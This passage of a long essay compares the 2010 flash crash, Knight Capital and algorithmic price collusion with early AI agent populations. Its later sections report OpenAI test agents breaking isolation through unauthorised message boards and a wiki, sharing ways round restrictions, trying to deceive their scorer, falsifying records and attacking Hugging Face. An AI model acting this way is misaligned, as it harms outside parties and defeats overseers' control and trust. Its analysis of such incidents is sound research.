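The exchange had designed its five-second pause for this kind of event. Many investors leave orders to sell automatically if the price drops to a certain level, so one sale can trigger the next. The exchange's software stops trading if carrying out such orders would move the E-mini's price by more than 6 points. During the pause, traders can place and cancel orders but cannot buy or sell, and trading restarts with an auction. CME Group's chairman, Terrence Duffy (2010), testified to the US Senate that the price had fallen 12.75 points in the half-second before the pause, on sales of only 1,100 contracts.

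Waddell & Reed's program had sold about 35,000 contracts by then. FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe* reports that the company kept selling until 2:51, so the program sold the rest while prices were rising. The size of the order therefore cannot explain the crash without the shortage of buyers.

The exchanges had no shared rule for pausing trading in individual shares, and some shares kept falling after the E-mini recovered. Accenture's price fell to one cent because the only buy orders left were placeholders that dealers had never expected to use. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made between 2:40 and 3:00 at prices at least 60% above or below those at 2:40.

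### The dispute over the cause

The exchange's records identified the account behind every trade, so researchers could check what the fast traders had done. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017) sorted more than 15,000 accounts by how much they traded and how much they held, and classed 16 as high-frequency traders. Those 16 accounts had made about a third of E-mini trades, by volume, in the three days before the crash.

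Kirilenko and colleagues compared the change in the fast traders' holdings with the change in price for every second of trading. The relationship was the same during the crash as on the three days before it. The fast traders' 16 accounts together never held more than about 4,000 contracts, while Waddell & Reed wanted to sell almost nineteen times as many. Shortly before the pause, the fast traders sold about 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier, and the price fell further. They were keeping their holdings small, as usual, which did no harm until many traders needed buyers at once.

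Prosecutors later also blamed Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' home. He had placed large sell orders that he meant to cancel, a form of manipulation called spoofing. He pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016 and admitted contributing to the crash, according to Fortune's *‘Flash Crash’ Trader Pleads Guilty to Fraud* (2016). The Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) reports that he avoided prison because he had helped the government catch other cheats.

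Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in another paper called *The Flash Crash*, doubted that Sarao had caused it. They examined every order in the E-mini market to the millisecond, including orders that never led to a trade. Sarao's orders were mostly well above the current price, and orders that far away had almost no relationship to later price movements. The data fitted the regulators' explanation better. They could not rule out that some program had watched for such distant orders and reacted to them, because the programs' designs are secret.

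They also questioned whether the pause had ended the crash. Reports of trades in a large share fund had been arriving later and later, so some traders were seeing old prices. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the system began to label these reports as late, and the recovery started immediately afterwards. This happened just after the five-second pause, so either or both could have brought buyers back. CME Group (2010) credited the pause and urged regulators to require similar ones across all markets.

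In a third paper, *The Flash Crash*, Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen point to the links between markets. Trading firms normally buy E-minis when they are cheap relative to shares and sell the shares, which keeps the two prices together. Menkveld and Yueshen found signs that this trade had broken down, which would have left Waddell & Reed selling to buyers in only one market. Their explanation is compatible with the regulators' account, and together the two explain most of what happened. The claim against Sarao has the weakest support. Nobody can rerun the afternoon without one of these factors, so their relative importance remains uncertain.

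### Knight Capital's faulty router

A 2012 accident at Knight Capital, a large American broker, was much easier to explain. Knight had left an old, unused function in its router, the program that sent customers' orders to the exchanges. In July it installed new code incorrectly, and on August 1 certain orders triggered the old function, which could not detect when an order was complete and kept sending more orders (SEC, *SEC Charges Knight Capital With Violations of Market Access Rule*).

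While handling 212 small orders, the router made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks in 45 minutes, according to the SEC's order against Knight. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. It lost more than $460 million. While trying to fix the problem, its engineers made it worse by removing the new code from the servers where it was working correctly.

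Knight could have found the fault in its software by testing one program, and investigators could trace it in one company's records. The flash crash had no such fault. Testing each fast trader's program separately would have shown that it kept its holdings small, as its owner intended.

### Trading pauses and August 24, 2015

Regulators responded to the flash crash with rules for the whole market as well as for individual firms. Within weeks, the SEC approved five-minute trading pauses for individual shares whose prices moved too fast, and in 2013 price bands began to replace these pauses. The market access rule, which the SEC adopted in November 2010, requires brokers to check orders automatically before sending them to an exchange, but Knight's checks were inadequate.

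Under the price bands in force in 2015, most large companies' shares could trade only within 5% of their average price over the previous five minutes. A share that had averaged $40 could trade between $38 and $42. The limit was 10% in the first 15 minutes of the trading day, when prices are least settled. If the price stayed at the edge of its band for 15 seconds, trading in that share stopped for five minutes.

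On August 24, 2015, American shares opened sharply lower because of fears about the Chinese economy, and the bands triggered 1,278 pauses. Exchange-traded products, mostly funds that hold many shares and trade like a single share, accounted for 1,058 of them, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*. Some of these funds traded for far less than the value of the shares they held.

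If a fund holds shares worth $100 and its own price falls to $80, a trading firm would normally buy the fund, sell the shares and keep the difference. Its buying would push the fund's price back up. But that morning, other safeguards against a crash delayed the start of trading on the New York Stock Exchange for nearly half of the shares the funds held. Firms could not sell those shares or be sure what they were worth, so many did not buy the funds. The funds fell until they hit their own bands and stopped trading too.

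A preliminary SEC study concluded that opening procedures and trading rules had worsened the volatility, according to The TRADE's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility*. But they were not the whole cause, since the price of a large fund that held Nasdaq shares also swung wildly even though all of those shares had opened on time, and 80% of exchange-traded products had no trading pauses. A survey of fund providers, dealers and exchange officials found wide agreement that the price bands should change, but no agreement on how (InvestmentNews' *ETF scrutiny continues after chaos of Aug. 24*).

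The pauses probably prevented some trades at absurd prices, but the SEC could not confirm this because it could not observe the same morning without them. Regulators had designed each safeguard to protect a single share or fund, but a fund's price depends on traders being able to trade its holdings.

### Pricing programs that learn to keep prices high

Programs also set retail prices, and the worry is that they settle on prices that are too high. *Institutional AI* (2026) traces research on competing pricing programs back to 1999 and cites a 2016 study that found such programs widespread among Amazon sellers. Competition law forbids firms to agree on prices, but it is much less clear what to do about programs that arrive at high prices without any agreement, a practice economists call algorithmic collusion. The idea emerged around 2015, according to *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing*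 (2026).

Two sellers can keep prices high without talking if each expects the other to punish a price cut. Suppose each earns $10 a week at the high price. A seller who undercuts the other earns $18 that week, but the other then cuts its price too, and both earn $6 a week from then on. If a seller values each week's profit at *d* times the profit of the week before, keeping the high price is better when

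10/(1 − *d*) > 18 + 6*d*/(1 − *d*),

which means when *d* is above two thirds. Patient sellers therefore have a reason to keep prices high.

In 2020 Emilio Calvano and colleagues published a simulation that tested whether simple learning programs would discover this for themselves. Their programs used Q-learning, a method that keeps a score for each possible price in each situation. After every round, a program updates the score of the price it has just charged:

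new score = (1 − *a*) × old score + *a* × (profit + *d* × best score in the next situation),

where *a* sets how fast it learns. At first the programs mostly tried prices at random, and later they mostly chose the price with the highest score. They could see past prices but could not communicate, and nobody told them to cooperate.

Pairs of programs typically ended up with 70 to 90% of the extra profit a monopoly would have made. If competition would have given them $100 and a monopoly $200, they made $170 to $190. To find out why, Calvano's team forced one program to cut its price. The other cut its price too, and over the next few rounds both returned to the original high price. The programs had learned to punish price cuts, so the high prices were not simply a failure to learn to compete.

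The programs needed about 850,000 rounds on average to settle. At one price change a minute, that would take more than a year and a half, and costs and customers would change in that time, so critics could reasonably doubt that this would happen in a real market.

The first field evidence came from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. German stations must report every price change to the authorities, and this data is public, but it did not include which stations used the software. So Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark and colleagues looked for stations that suddenly began to change prices more often and respond faster to rivals. In the 2020 version of their study, a station's margin (the difference between what it pays for fuel and what it charges) rose by about 9% on average after it apparently adopted the software, but only if it had competitors nearby.

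The clearest result came from places with just two stations, where margins did not change if one station adopted the software but rose by 28% if both did. A station making 8 cents a litre, for example, would then make a little over 10. The increase began only about a year after both had adopted, which is consistent with programs slowly learning not to compete. But Assad and her colleagues could not inspect the software, and stations chose whether to use it. They tried to correct for that choice by using decisions made at the brands' headquarters, which depend less on conditions at any one station.

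Language models may need much less time because they start with some knowledge of markets. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) discusses experiments by Sara Fish and colleagues in which pricing agents built on language models soon charged more than the competitive price without any instruction to collude. Small changes in the wording of the agents' instructions affected how far their prices rose above the competitive level. *Institutional AI* describes a 2024 experiment in which simulated firms run by language models divided a market without communicating, each specialising in different products.

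Most such experiments use identical or nearly identical agents, which makes collusion easier. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) shows that high prices are harder to sustain when agents differ in patience. In the example above, a seller with *d* = 0.9 would keep the high price, but a rival with *d* = 0.5 would undercut it. Real firms differ in many such ways, so the experiments may overstate the danger. The experiments would be a better guide to real markets if many firms bought the same model and gave it similar instructions.

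### What people had forecast

CME Group had anticipated this kind of accident and had already built a pause to stop automatic sales from triggering one another. After the crash, Madhavan (2012) warned in *Exchange-Traded Funds, Market Structure, and the Flash Crash* that new rules would help but that a different trigger could still cause another flash crash. The market turmoil of August 2015 and the sudden collapse of the pound on October 7, 2016 supported this warning.

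Forecasts of direction were rarer. In a simulation, Aldrich and colleagues found that the chance of a flash crash depends on the ratio of fast traders to investors who trade on what companies are worth. Regulators can monitor this ratio, but they can't use it to predict when a crash will happen. Nobody forecast the details of May 6, and Aldrich and colleagues argue that even if Sarao's orders did cause the crash, neither he nor anyone else could have foreseen that they would.

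Forecasters did better with pricing. By 2018, two years before the German study, Calvano's team was circulating simulation results that correctly predicted higher prices when competing sellers all use learning programs. German stations had begun to use the software in 2017, so the simulation came before the evidence of higher margins but probably not before the software was in use. Economists could not have used it to predict how much more petrol would cost in Germany, but they could use it to decide what to look for. Nobody had made a comparable forecast of Facebook's effect on students.

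### What carries over to AI agents

AI agents could react alike for the same reason that fast traders did. Suppose 100,000 travellers use agents built on one model, and a false rumour spreads that an airline is about to fail. If one agent decides to cancel its user's booking, most of the others probably will too, and the cancellations could leave the airline short of cash. Each agent's decision would have been sensible for its user. As with the fast traders, testing the agents one at a time would not reveal the problem.

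Speed makes this worse because people cannot step in. Perrow would call both systems tightly coupled. The flash crash also shows why separate stopping rules for each participant aren't enough. When a fast trader reached its limit and sold, it protected itself but pushed the price down for everyone else. The exchange's pause applied to all traders at once and gave buyers time to return, although it may not have been the only reason they did.

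A market-wide pause requires an operator that can see all the trades and stop them. An exchange can do this, and it can also cancel trades afterwards. Agents that send email, book hotels and buy things from thousands of websites have no such operator. Payment companies may come closest, since they could delay purchases when agents' spending suddenly jumps. They would have to pause related purchases together to avoid repeating the mistake of August 2015. If hotel bookings stopped while flights stayed on sale, agents might buy flights for trips their users could no longer take.

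Trading programs were also easier to predict than AI agents are likely to be. The fast traders' strategy was so stable that their trading on three ordinary days was enough to predict how they would trade in a crash. Trading programs could only buy, sell or cancel orders, so even Knight's router could do little harm beyond losing money. An AI agent can choose a new approach when its first one fails, and it can also write to people or run programs.

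In *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026) argue that trading programs form a society of the firms that run them, not of agents, because the programs carry out strategies that people chose. The programs therefore fail one of the paper's four tests for an agent society. This is a sensible way to assign responsibility, and it fits Knight exactly. But they also describe any collective pattern among such programs as strictly a consequence of human design choices, which explains less than it seems to, because the firms chose how their own programs would trade but none of them chose the crash. Calvano's programs are harder to classify, since people chose how the programs would learn but not the punishments they learned.

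## The first populations of AI agents, 2023–2026

In the view of Lee and colleagues, a society of agents must have four properties, and no group of agents yet has all of them. They do not count trading programs as such a society.

The agents must have objectives of their own that they would pursue even against the interests of other agents or of the system as a whole. These objectives can be identical, as when every agent in a market wants to maximise its own profit. A planner, a programmer and a reviewer that write software together do not qualify, because each works only for the common product. The agents also need shared rules for what they may do, what they can see and what happens when one breaks a rule. They must be autonomous, making most of the decisions even if a person sets the goal. Finally, many of them must interact over a long period. ChatGPT does not meet the last requirement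 despite its billion users, because its separate conversations form no lasting relationships.

The definition sets no thresholds, so it can't settle borderline cases. Lee and colleagues want researchers to turn the four properties into measurable quantities. The definition also excludes agents that meet on the open internet without common rules. Such agents can do damage together, so a broader term, "agent population", is useful. It means any group of AI agents that can affect one another, whether or not anyone meant them to.

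### A simulated town and a naming game

In 2023 Joon Sung Park and colleagues at Stanford and Google published *Generative Agents*, which describes a simulated town of 25 agents. A language model controlled each one, starting from a paragraph about the agent's job, character and acquaintances. The software recorded what each agent saw and did in a diary, and before each decision it retrieved the entries that seemed most useful. From time to time the model also drew general conclusions from the diary and planned the agent's day.

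The researchers gave one agent the idea of holding a Valentine's Day party and another the idea of running for mayor. After two simulated days, 13 of the 25 agents knew about the party and 8 knew about the candidacy. Five of the 12 invited agents came to the party. The share of pairs of agents who knew each other rose from 17% to 74%.

Without a script, the agents spread news of the party, and some came at the agreed time. But the researchers had planted the idea, and the agents were unusually agreeable, probably because companies train language models to be helpful. Lee and colleagues cite the agents' cooperative goals and the town's small size as reasons against calling it a society.

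In 2025 Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli published a simpler experiment that they could repeat many times. They drew pairs of agents at random from groups of 24 to 200 and asked each to choose a name, such as a letter of the alphabet, from a list. Both agents gained points if their choices matched and lost points otherwise. Whole groups came to agree on one name, even though each agent remembered only its own last few rounds and did not know it belonged to a larger group.

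Groups could strongly favour one name even when single agents did not. This was more interesting than the agreement itself, which is not very surprising when the points reward it. Such a preference can emerge if agents' reactions to a failed match depend on which name they said. Suppose agents start by choosing Q or M equally often. After a failed match, those that said Q switch to M 60% of the time, but those that said M switch to Q only 40% of the time. No agent prefers M at the start, but each failed match tends to move the group towards it. As with the fast traders, tests of single agents could miss this emergent behaviour, a group pattern that can't be found by examining members one at a time.

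Ashery and colleagues also looked for tipping points. Once a group had settled on a name, the researchers added agents that always chose a different one, and the whole group switched if there were enough of them. The share needed ranged from a few per cent to about two thirds, depending on the model and the name, so a tipping point measured for one model may be a poor guide to another. In a similar experiment with people, which Baronchelli and others published in 2018, about 25% was enough. The AI agents in each group were copies of the same model with the same aim, whereas agents that act for different customers will often have different aims.

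### Moltbook

Moltbook is a social network on which AI agents post and people can only watch. According to *The Crowd in the Machine* (Simon, 2026), it opened in late January 2026, and hundreds of thousands of agents joined within weeks. People set up the agents and give them instructions, but no researcher designed what the agents would talk about. Some soon appeared to be founding religions and declaring independence from humans.

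David Holtz analysed the first three and a half days, which included 6,159 agents, about 14,000 posts and 115,000 comments. As in human social networks, a few agents produced much of the activity while most did little (a heavy-tailed distribution), and pairs of agents were on average about three steps apart.

Short paths are weak evidence of a society, however, because random commenting would also produce them. If each of 6,159 agents had ten contacts chosen at random, it could reach about 1,000 agents in three steps and, in principle, 10,000 in four.

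The conversations looked much less human. About 93% of comments got no reply, and only about a fifth of the links between agents ran in both directions. Roughly a third of the messages were exact copies of a few popular templates. A later, larger analysis by Zerhoudi and colleagues, which Simon summarises, found that most agents never returned to threads they had started and that most comments had no argumentative connection to the post they answered.

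Ming Li and colleagues tested for socialisation, in which members of a group influence one another and become more alike. The average content of the site stabilised quickly, but individual agents hardly changed in response to the agents they dealt with, and no agent kept a leading position for long. Frequent contact among many agents was evidently not enough to make them influence one another.

It is also unclear how much of Moltbook the agents wrote by themselves. *The Moltbook Illusion*, by Ning Li, investigates this using the timing of posts. The software behind many of the agents activates them at regular intervals, so their posts are evenly spaced unless a person prompts them. The study examined about 22,000 agents and could not trace any of six famous episodes, including the supposed religions, to a clearly autonomous agent. Four accounts produced about a third of all comments.

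Owners had to reconnect their agents after a 44-hour shutdown, which created a natural experiment. Nearly nine in ten of the first agents to return had irregular posting patterns, as one would expect if people were closely involved with them. Irregular timing is indirect evidence of human involvement, since an agent that responds to events could also post irregularly.

Simon also cites studies that take Moltbook's social life more seriously and describe token economies, manifestos and the beginnings of government. He suggests that these studies and the sceptical ones examined different parts of the same site. If Ning Li is right, people may also have written or prompted some of the most striking material. Moltbook is good evidence of what happens when many people send agents to one place, but weaker evidence of what the agents would do on their own.

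### The unplanned populations at OpenAI

In 2026, OpenAI's agents formed two populations that the company had not intended. One used DseWiki, a German-language programming site that had received about twenty edits in the previous ten years. OpenAI had given agents timed research tasks and allowed them to read the web but not to write on it. From May onwards, agents wrote on DseWiki anyway, sharing answers and advice on getting around their restrictions. Fortune (2026) reported on September 7 that they had used the site for roughly two months.

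The Nightingale collective, a group of independent researchers, discovered this in late August while searching the internet for unauthorised agent activity. Its members told Reuters they had found more than 15,000 edits. Simon, citing the collective's published reconstruction, gives about 17,000 edits under more than 3,700 names. One agent could use several names, so the number of names is not a count of agents. On September 9, Fortune (2026) reported that researchers had found several more websites with similar activity.

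The other population formed in July during ExploitGym, a test of whether AI models can break into a program through a particular flaw. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents and meant each to work alone. On July 8 some of them found a way to leave messages for one another. Within three hours of the first message on what became the main message board, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports an investigation for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. It found that by July 13 roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 had taken part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. About 95% of the agents were copies of one unreleased research model, and the other 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public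 model. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* describes the research model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol.

### How the agents divided the work

Agents first used the board to ask for help. Later, dozens and then hundreds of them joined larger projects. One agent became a coordinator after an earlier agent with the same task passed on its notes. It sent hundreds of assignments, about 10% of those on the board while it was active. Other agents passed on parts of these assignments, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that came from the coordinator.

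The agents also developed conventions, as Ashery's had, but for practical problems that nobody had set them. When the main page became too crowded, one agent created a mailbox for its own messages, but nobody used it. About five hours later another agent, apparently unaware of the first attempt, did the same. This time the mailbox was used, and other agents adopted the practice. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began signing their messages so that others could check who had sent them. At least 19 agents did so, in 429 messages.

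They also had words for claiming a job, asking others to wait and vetoing a plan. In one team, the agent responsible for a shared file stopped responding. A teammate announced a countdown, waited for objections and then replaced the file. When the missing agent returned, it thanked the teammate. But the conventions often failed. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky step, too little time for anyone to answer.

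Some agents risked ending their own runs to help the group. One promised to carry out an experiment that would probably ruin its chance of passing the test, then tried to put it off. A peer pressed it to keep its promise because the result could help hundreds of others. The first agent reasoned that "continuity and fairness says go" and appears to have gone ahead. Wijk and colleagues noticed no agents free-riding on others' work.

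They think the group reached some goals that no single agent of similar ability could have reached. They are less sure how much the coordination helped overall, since it may also have distracted agents from their tasks. By July 13 the group had not found a general way to deceive the test. A large share of the agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped running at the same moment early on July 12, probably because something outside the group ended their runs.

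Jack Clark, a co-founder of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, worries that agents with their own channels could more easily develop harmful goals. In *Import AI 472* (2026), he suggests that such escapes may be "the new normal". In July the agents did develop a shared project, but its purpose was still to pass the test.

### A shared mistake

The project rested on the agents' false belief that the scorer would inspect the record of their work and reject any answer they had obtained improperly. OpenAI had not set up such an inspection, but the agents had concluded that there would be one after reading the research paper that describes the test. Many of them had tasks they could not solve in the permitted way, because the flaw they had to use did not allow a break-in. Within hours they had worked out the required answers by a shortcut, and they could have passed by submitting them.

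The agents spent days looking for ways to deceive the scorer, including falsifying their records. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour, 97 said they wanted information about the scorer or access to it, and 21 mentioned helping their peers. Agents could give more than one reason.

Simon uses "belief" only to mean a statement that agents repeated and acted on, without assuming anything about their inner life. He points out that the agents confirmed this belief to each other even though none of them had seen an inspection. It is as if ten people told you that a train leaves at noon after reading the same outdated timetable. Signed messages could not correct the mistake, because a signature shows who made a claim but doesn't show whether it is true.

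The agents did better when events could prove them wrong. Their computers sometimes restarted without warning, and an early theory was that they were running out of memory. That theory lost support after agents reported restarts when plenty of memory was free. When one agent predicted the next wave of restarts from very little evidence, others soon pointed out that it had been wrong. The belief about the scorer was much harder to test, because an agent normally stopped running once it had submitted its answer and could not tell the others whether it had passed.

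### Agents that declined, and the limits of the evidence

Over 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack joined it. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task. One went ahead because its task was impossible and there were "peers doing it".

One agent judged the activity malicious and avoided it. Another wanted to email a researcher to ask for access to some data, but consulted the group first and dropped the idea when a peer vetoed the email as an attempt to manipulate a real person. Despite that objection, the peer played a leading part in the attack. According to Simon, OpenAI also reported that some agents "walked away" from the group. Wijk and colleagues found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none did so.

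The 90% figure applies only to agents that were already using an unauthorised board. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents, but the investigators had data only on those that had some contact with the board, so the investigators can't say how many would have joined if every agent had found it.

The counts of agents and messages are fairly reliable. Wijk and colleagues tried to trace a random sample of 100 messages to their authors, and concluded that the agents in their data had produced well over 95% of the relevant activity. Their account of motives is weaker. They had six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 records, most of them extremely long, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol, which had itself taken part in the attack, to read them. The model made mistakes that they did not notice for some time, and it often adopted the agents' point of view. They warn that it may have made the agents look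 better coordinated than they were. About 7% of the records also contained entries that the agents had falsified, though the cases found were small tests.

OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but the investigators state that this took out nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. Their remit did not include how the behaviour arose in training.

The table compares the populations on the four properties. The entries for the town, the naming game and Moltbook mostly follow Lee and colleagues. The last row applies their definition to the findings of Wijk and colleagues.

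| Population | Objectives of their own | Shared rules | Autonomy | Scale and lasting interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park's town | Weak: cooperative goals | Set by the researchers | Yes | No: 25 agents |
| Ashery's naming game | Weak: all rewarded for agreeing | Set by the researchers | Yes | Limited: up to 200 agents |
| Moltbook | Unclear | Set by the platform | Unclear | Yes |
| OpenAI's test agents | Partly: separate tasks, sometimes given up for the group | Informal, without reliable enforcement | Yes | About 1,200 agents, for less than a week |

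OpenAI's test agents probably came closer to a society than the agents on Moltbook did, although nobody had built them a place to meet. They depended on one another's work and changed their behaviour in response to it, but their clearest shortcoming as a society was a lack of time.

### People in a disaster, or copies of one model

Simon, who works at Microsoft Security, spent years studying how people communicate in emergencies. He compares the agents with people whose telephones and official news have failed. These people gather on whatever channel still works, form new groups, invent rules and make sacrifices to help strangers. During the 2013 attack on the Westgate shopping centre in Nairobi, for example, the public and the emergency services gathered on Twitter, where one shared hashtag replaced the competing ones.

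Crowds in disasters also correct some of their mistakes, but only when they can check what they hear. After one earthquake, people on Twitter questioned or denied false rumours more often than true reports. Simon found the opposite under the military gag order that followed the kidnapping of three Israeli teenagers. Rumours spread on WhatsApp, where their origin was hard to trace, and officials corrected none of them. The agents' experience was similar, since they could observe the restarts but not the scorer.

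The comparison leads Simon to separate three questions that people easily confuse: whether a group coordinates well, whether its beliefs are true, and whether it stays within its authority. OpenAI's agents coordinated fairly well, so a developer who measured only coordination would have given them a good rating, even though they held a false belief and broke into another company's systems.

Simon also suggests why Moltbook seemed hollow. Its agents had no task that required them to cooperate, whereas OpenAI's had a hard problem and something to gain. But such pressure is not enough to produce cooperation. He cites Silo-Bench, a set of tasks that agents can solve only by combining the information each one holds. In more than 1,600 runs, agents exchanged plenty of messages but often failed to combine it correctly, and groups of 50 or more never succeeded on the hardest tasks.

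The comparison has limits. People in a disaster lose contact with others they already know, while these agents had never had an approved way to communicate. Simon looked for parallels among behaviours that investigators had already picked out as interesting, so he could easily have missed behaviour that did not fit. He found self-sacrifice documented only in the July population. He does not treat the two OpenAI cases as independent confirmations, since the agents came from the same developer.

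OpenAI offers a different explanation in its technical report on the incident. It trains its models to work in teams using an official communication tool, and believes they carried the habit of teamwork over to situations where the tool was switched off. In one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but serious cases, such as sharing data that agents should have kept separate, rose sharply. Training had sometimes rewarded such behaviour because it helped agents finish their tasks.

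The tasks mattered too. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 problems in the test, or 22%, but these made up 93% of the problems that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved problem was therefore about

(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) = 47

times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved. OpenAI had isolated the agents with solvable problems just as strictly, so isolation by itself does not explain who used the board. Agents also took part more often when OpenAI let them reason for longer.

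The agents probably cooperated more easily because they were copies of one model. They often understood messages that seemed too short to make sense on their own. Wijk and colleagues suggest that this may be because the same or similar models were working on similar tasks. That similarity could also explain why so many agents accepted the same mistake about the scorer, in which case nuclear engineers would call the similarity a common cause.

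OpenAI has an interest in describing the incident as an unusual and fixable result of training and faulty tasks, but its figures fit that explanation well. Simon accepts that training may have produced the behaviour but argues that his comparison still describes how the group worked once it existed. The two accounts are compatible, but they suggest different precautions. If agents under pressure tend to look for any available channel, developers should give them an official one and monitor it. If the habit comes from training, developers should stop rewarding it and remove impossible tasks.

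Researchers could test how much each explanation contributes by giving isolated agents either solvable or impossible tasks, and by comparing a model trained for teamwork with one trained without it. They could also mix models from several developers to see whether cooperation depends on the agents being similar. Outsiders cannot run these tests on the model that led the July attack, because OpenAI has deactivated and encrypted it.

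## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The table compares how the eight changes spread, what they cost and how anyone found out.

| Case | Speed of spread | Comparison group | Delay until harm was known | Who bore the cost | Reversible? | Rule or institution that followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power looms | 1% to 95% of cotton cloth in 33 years | None for wages | Weavers' pay: years; national wages: over a century | Hand-loom weavers | No | Votes and unions, decades later |
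| Factory electricity | 5% to 78% of factory power in 30 years | Industries that electrified less | No comparable harm; gains measured only in 1961 | Owners of old plants | Hardly | Power utilities |
| Nuclear power | About 50 American stations by 1975 | None | Accidents: days; their true rate: still uncertain | Neighbours and station owners | Not after a large release | Simulators of each station |
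| End of central planning | Basic rules changed within a few years | Some 25 countries | Recession: months; cause of extra deaths: still disputed | Workers, above all Russian men | Reformers tried to prevent it | European Union law in Central Europe |
| Social media | 4.3 billion people in 17 years | Colleges without Facebook | About 16 years | Users, though how much is disputed | Hard for one person alone | Australia's age limit |
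| ChatGPT update | 500 million weekly users in two days | Users of the old version, compared only on approval | Flattery: three days; effect on lives: unknown | Users | Yes, in about a day | OpenAI's test for sycophancy |
| Trading and pricing programs | Years, though the 2010 crash took minutes | Petrol stations without the software | Crash: minutes; petrol prices: three years | Investors and drivers | Partly: exchanges cancelled trades | Trading pauses and price bands |
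| AI agent populations | About 1,200 agents in five days | Agents with solvable tasks | About three months for DseWiki | Hugging Face | Agents yes, break-in no | An outside investigation |

The next table grades the forecasts. "None" means that nobody is known to have made one.

| Case | Kind | Direction | Detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power looms | Right (Ricardo, 1821) | Luddites right about weavers; length of the wage pause missed | None |
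| Factory electricity | Right | Right, but expected too soon | None |
| Nuclear power | Right about causes | Right: fewer accidents per reactor | Meltdown rate too low, probably by a factor of three to five |
| End of central planning | Recession and inflation right; deaths missed | Right, but recovery came years late | Wrong, except for Hungarian inflation |
| Social media | Right about some benefits and harms | Forecasters disagreed | None |
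| ChatGPT update | Right | Right | None |
| Trading and pricing programs | Right | Right for prices; rare for crashes | None |
| AI agent populations | Partly: agents had formed conventions in experiments | None | None |

### Patterns and their exceptions

People usually foresaw what kind of thing could happen, but almost never the details. The end of central planning was an exception in both respects. Hardly anyone considered that deaths might rise, yet the forecast for Hungarian inflation was almost exact. Hungary had already freed most of its prices, which suggests that detailed forecasts are most accurate when little is about to change.

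The good record of predicting the kind of effect partly reflects hindsight, because historians tend to remember which of the many forecasts came true. Ricardo gets credit for his 1821 chapter, but two years earlier he had told Parliament the opposite. A fair assessment would need a list of forecasts compiled before the outcome was known. The forecasts in the IMF's programmes and the *Reactor Safety Study* come closest to this, and both sets were poor on detail.

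Forecasters mostly got the direction of change right, but improvements tended to arrive later than expected, as in electrified factories and in Russia. Nuclear safety is a partial exception, although the evidence that accidents became rarer is mixed.

How long a harm stayed hidden depended more on the kind of harm than on how fast the technology spread. Social media and the ChatGPT update both reached hundreds of millions of people, but users could see ChatGPT's flattery in a single answer, while a small rise in depression showed up only in surveys. The weavers are an exception, because their losses were gradual and Parliament still heard about them at the time. They knew what they used to earn and shared a trade, so they could petition. A teenager who is slightly more anxious than she would otherwise have been has no such figure to cite. DseWiki is an exception in the other direction, because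 the agents' messages were on a public website but nobody looked at them for months.

Most of the useful comparison groups arose by accident, such as the colleges that did not yet have Facebook. But a comparison group is not always enough. Comparing some 25 countries did not settle why so many Russian men died, and OpenAI had a comparison group for its update but measured the wrong thing.

Much of the harm fell on people who had little say in the change, such as weavers, people living near reactors and drivers buying petrol. Social media and the ChatGPT update are exceptions, since most of the people at risk had chosen to use the product. Consent was still a problem, because students who joined Facebook knew what it did but not how it would affect them.

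Rules followed quickly after sudden accidents and slowly after gradual harm. American regulators approved trading pauses within weeks of the flash crash, while Australia's age limit for social media took effect more than 21 years after Facebook began. The exception is CME Group's five-second pause, which was already in place before the crash. Changes were easiest to reverse when they were recent and one organisation controlled them, as with OpenAI's April update to GPT-4o. OpenAI took six months to retire GPT-4o itself.

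### How to test an analogy

These patterns suggest what to look for, but anyone who applies a particular case to AI has to check that it fits. Counting similarities is a poor way to check. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* gives an example from the philosopher Peter Achinstein. Being the same colour, for swans, and being the same length, for lines, are relations that obey the same logical rules. For instance, if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C. Swans of the same colour are often found in groups, but nobody would conclude that lines of the same length are too, because these shared rules have nothing to do with why swans gather.

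In 1966 the philosopher Mary Hesse proposed stricter conditions for reasoning by analogy. The two cases must share observable features, those features must be causally connected to the result in the old case, and the new case must have everything essential to that result. In practice, a forecaster can list the features that produced the old result, check whether each is present now, and then look for anything new that would reverse the result. The last step is easy to forget because nobody can find the new feature by studying the old case. For example, no machine in the history of British wages could learn new kinds of work the way people could.

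The historian Ernest May and Richard Neustadt, a scholar of the American presidency, designed a quicker exercise for officials in their 1986 book *Thinking in Time*. In May's version, as described in the Belfer Center's *Applied History Manifesto*, the official writes the analogy at the top of a page, draws a line down the middle and lists similarities on one side and differences on the other. Anyone who cannot think of three of each should consult a historian. War on the Rocks' *A Framework for Foresight* describes some of the book's other methods. In one, officials sort statements about the present into what is known, unclear and presumed, then ask what new evidence would change a presumption.

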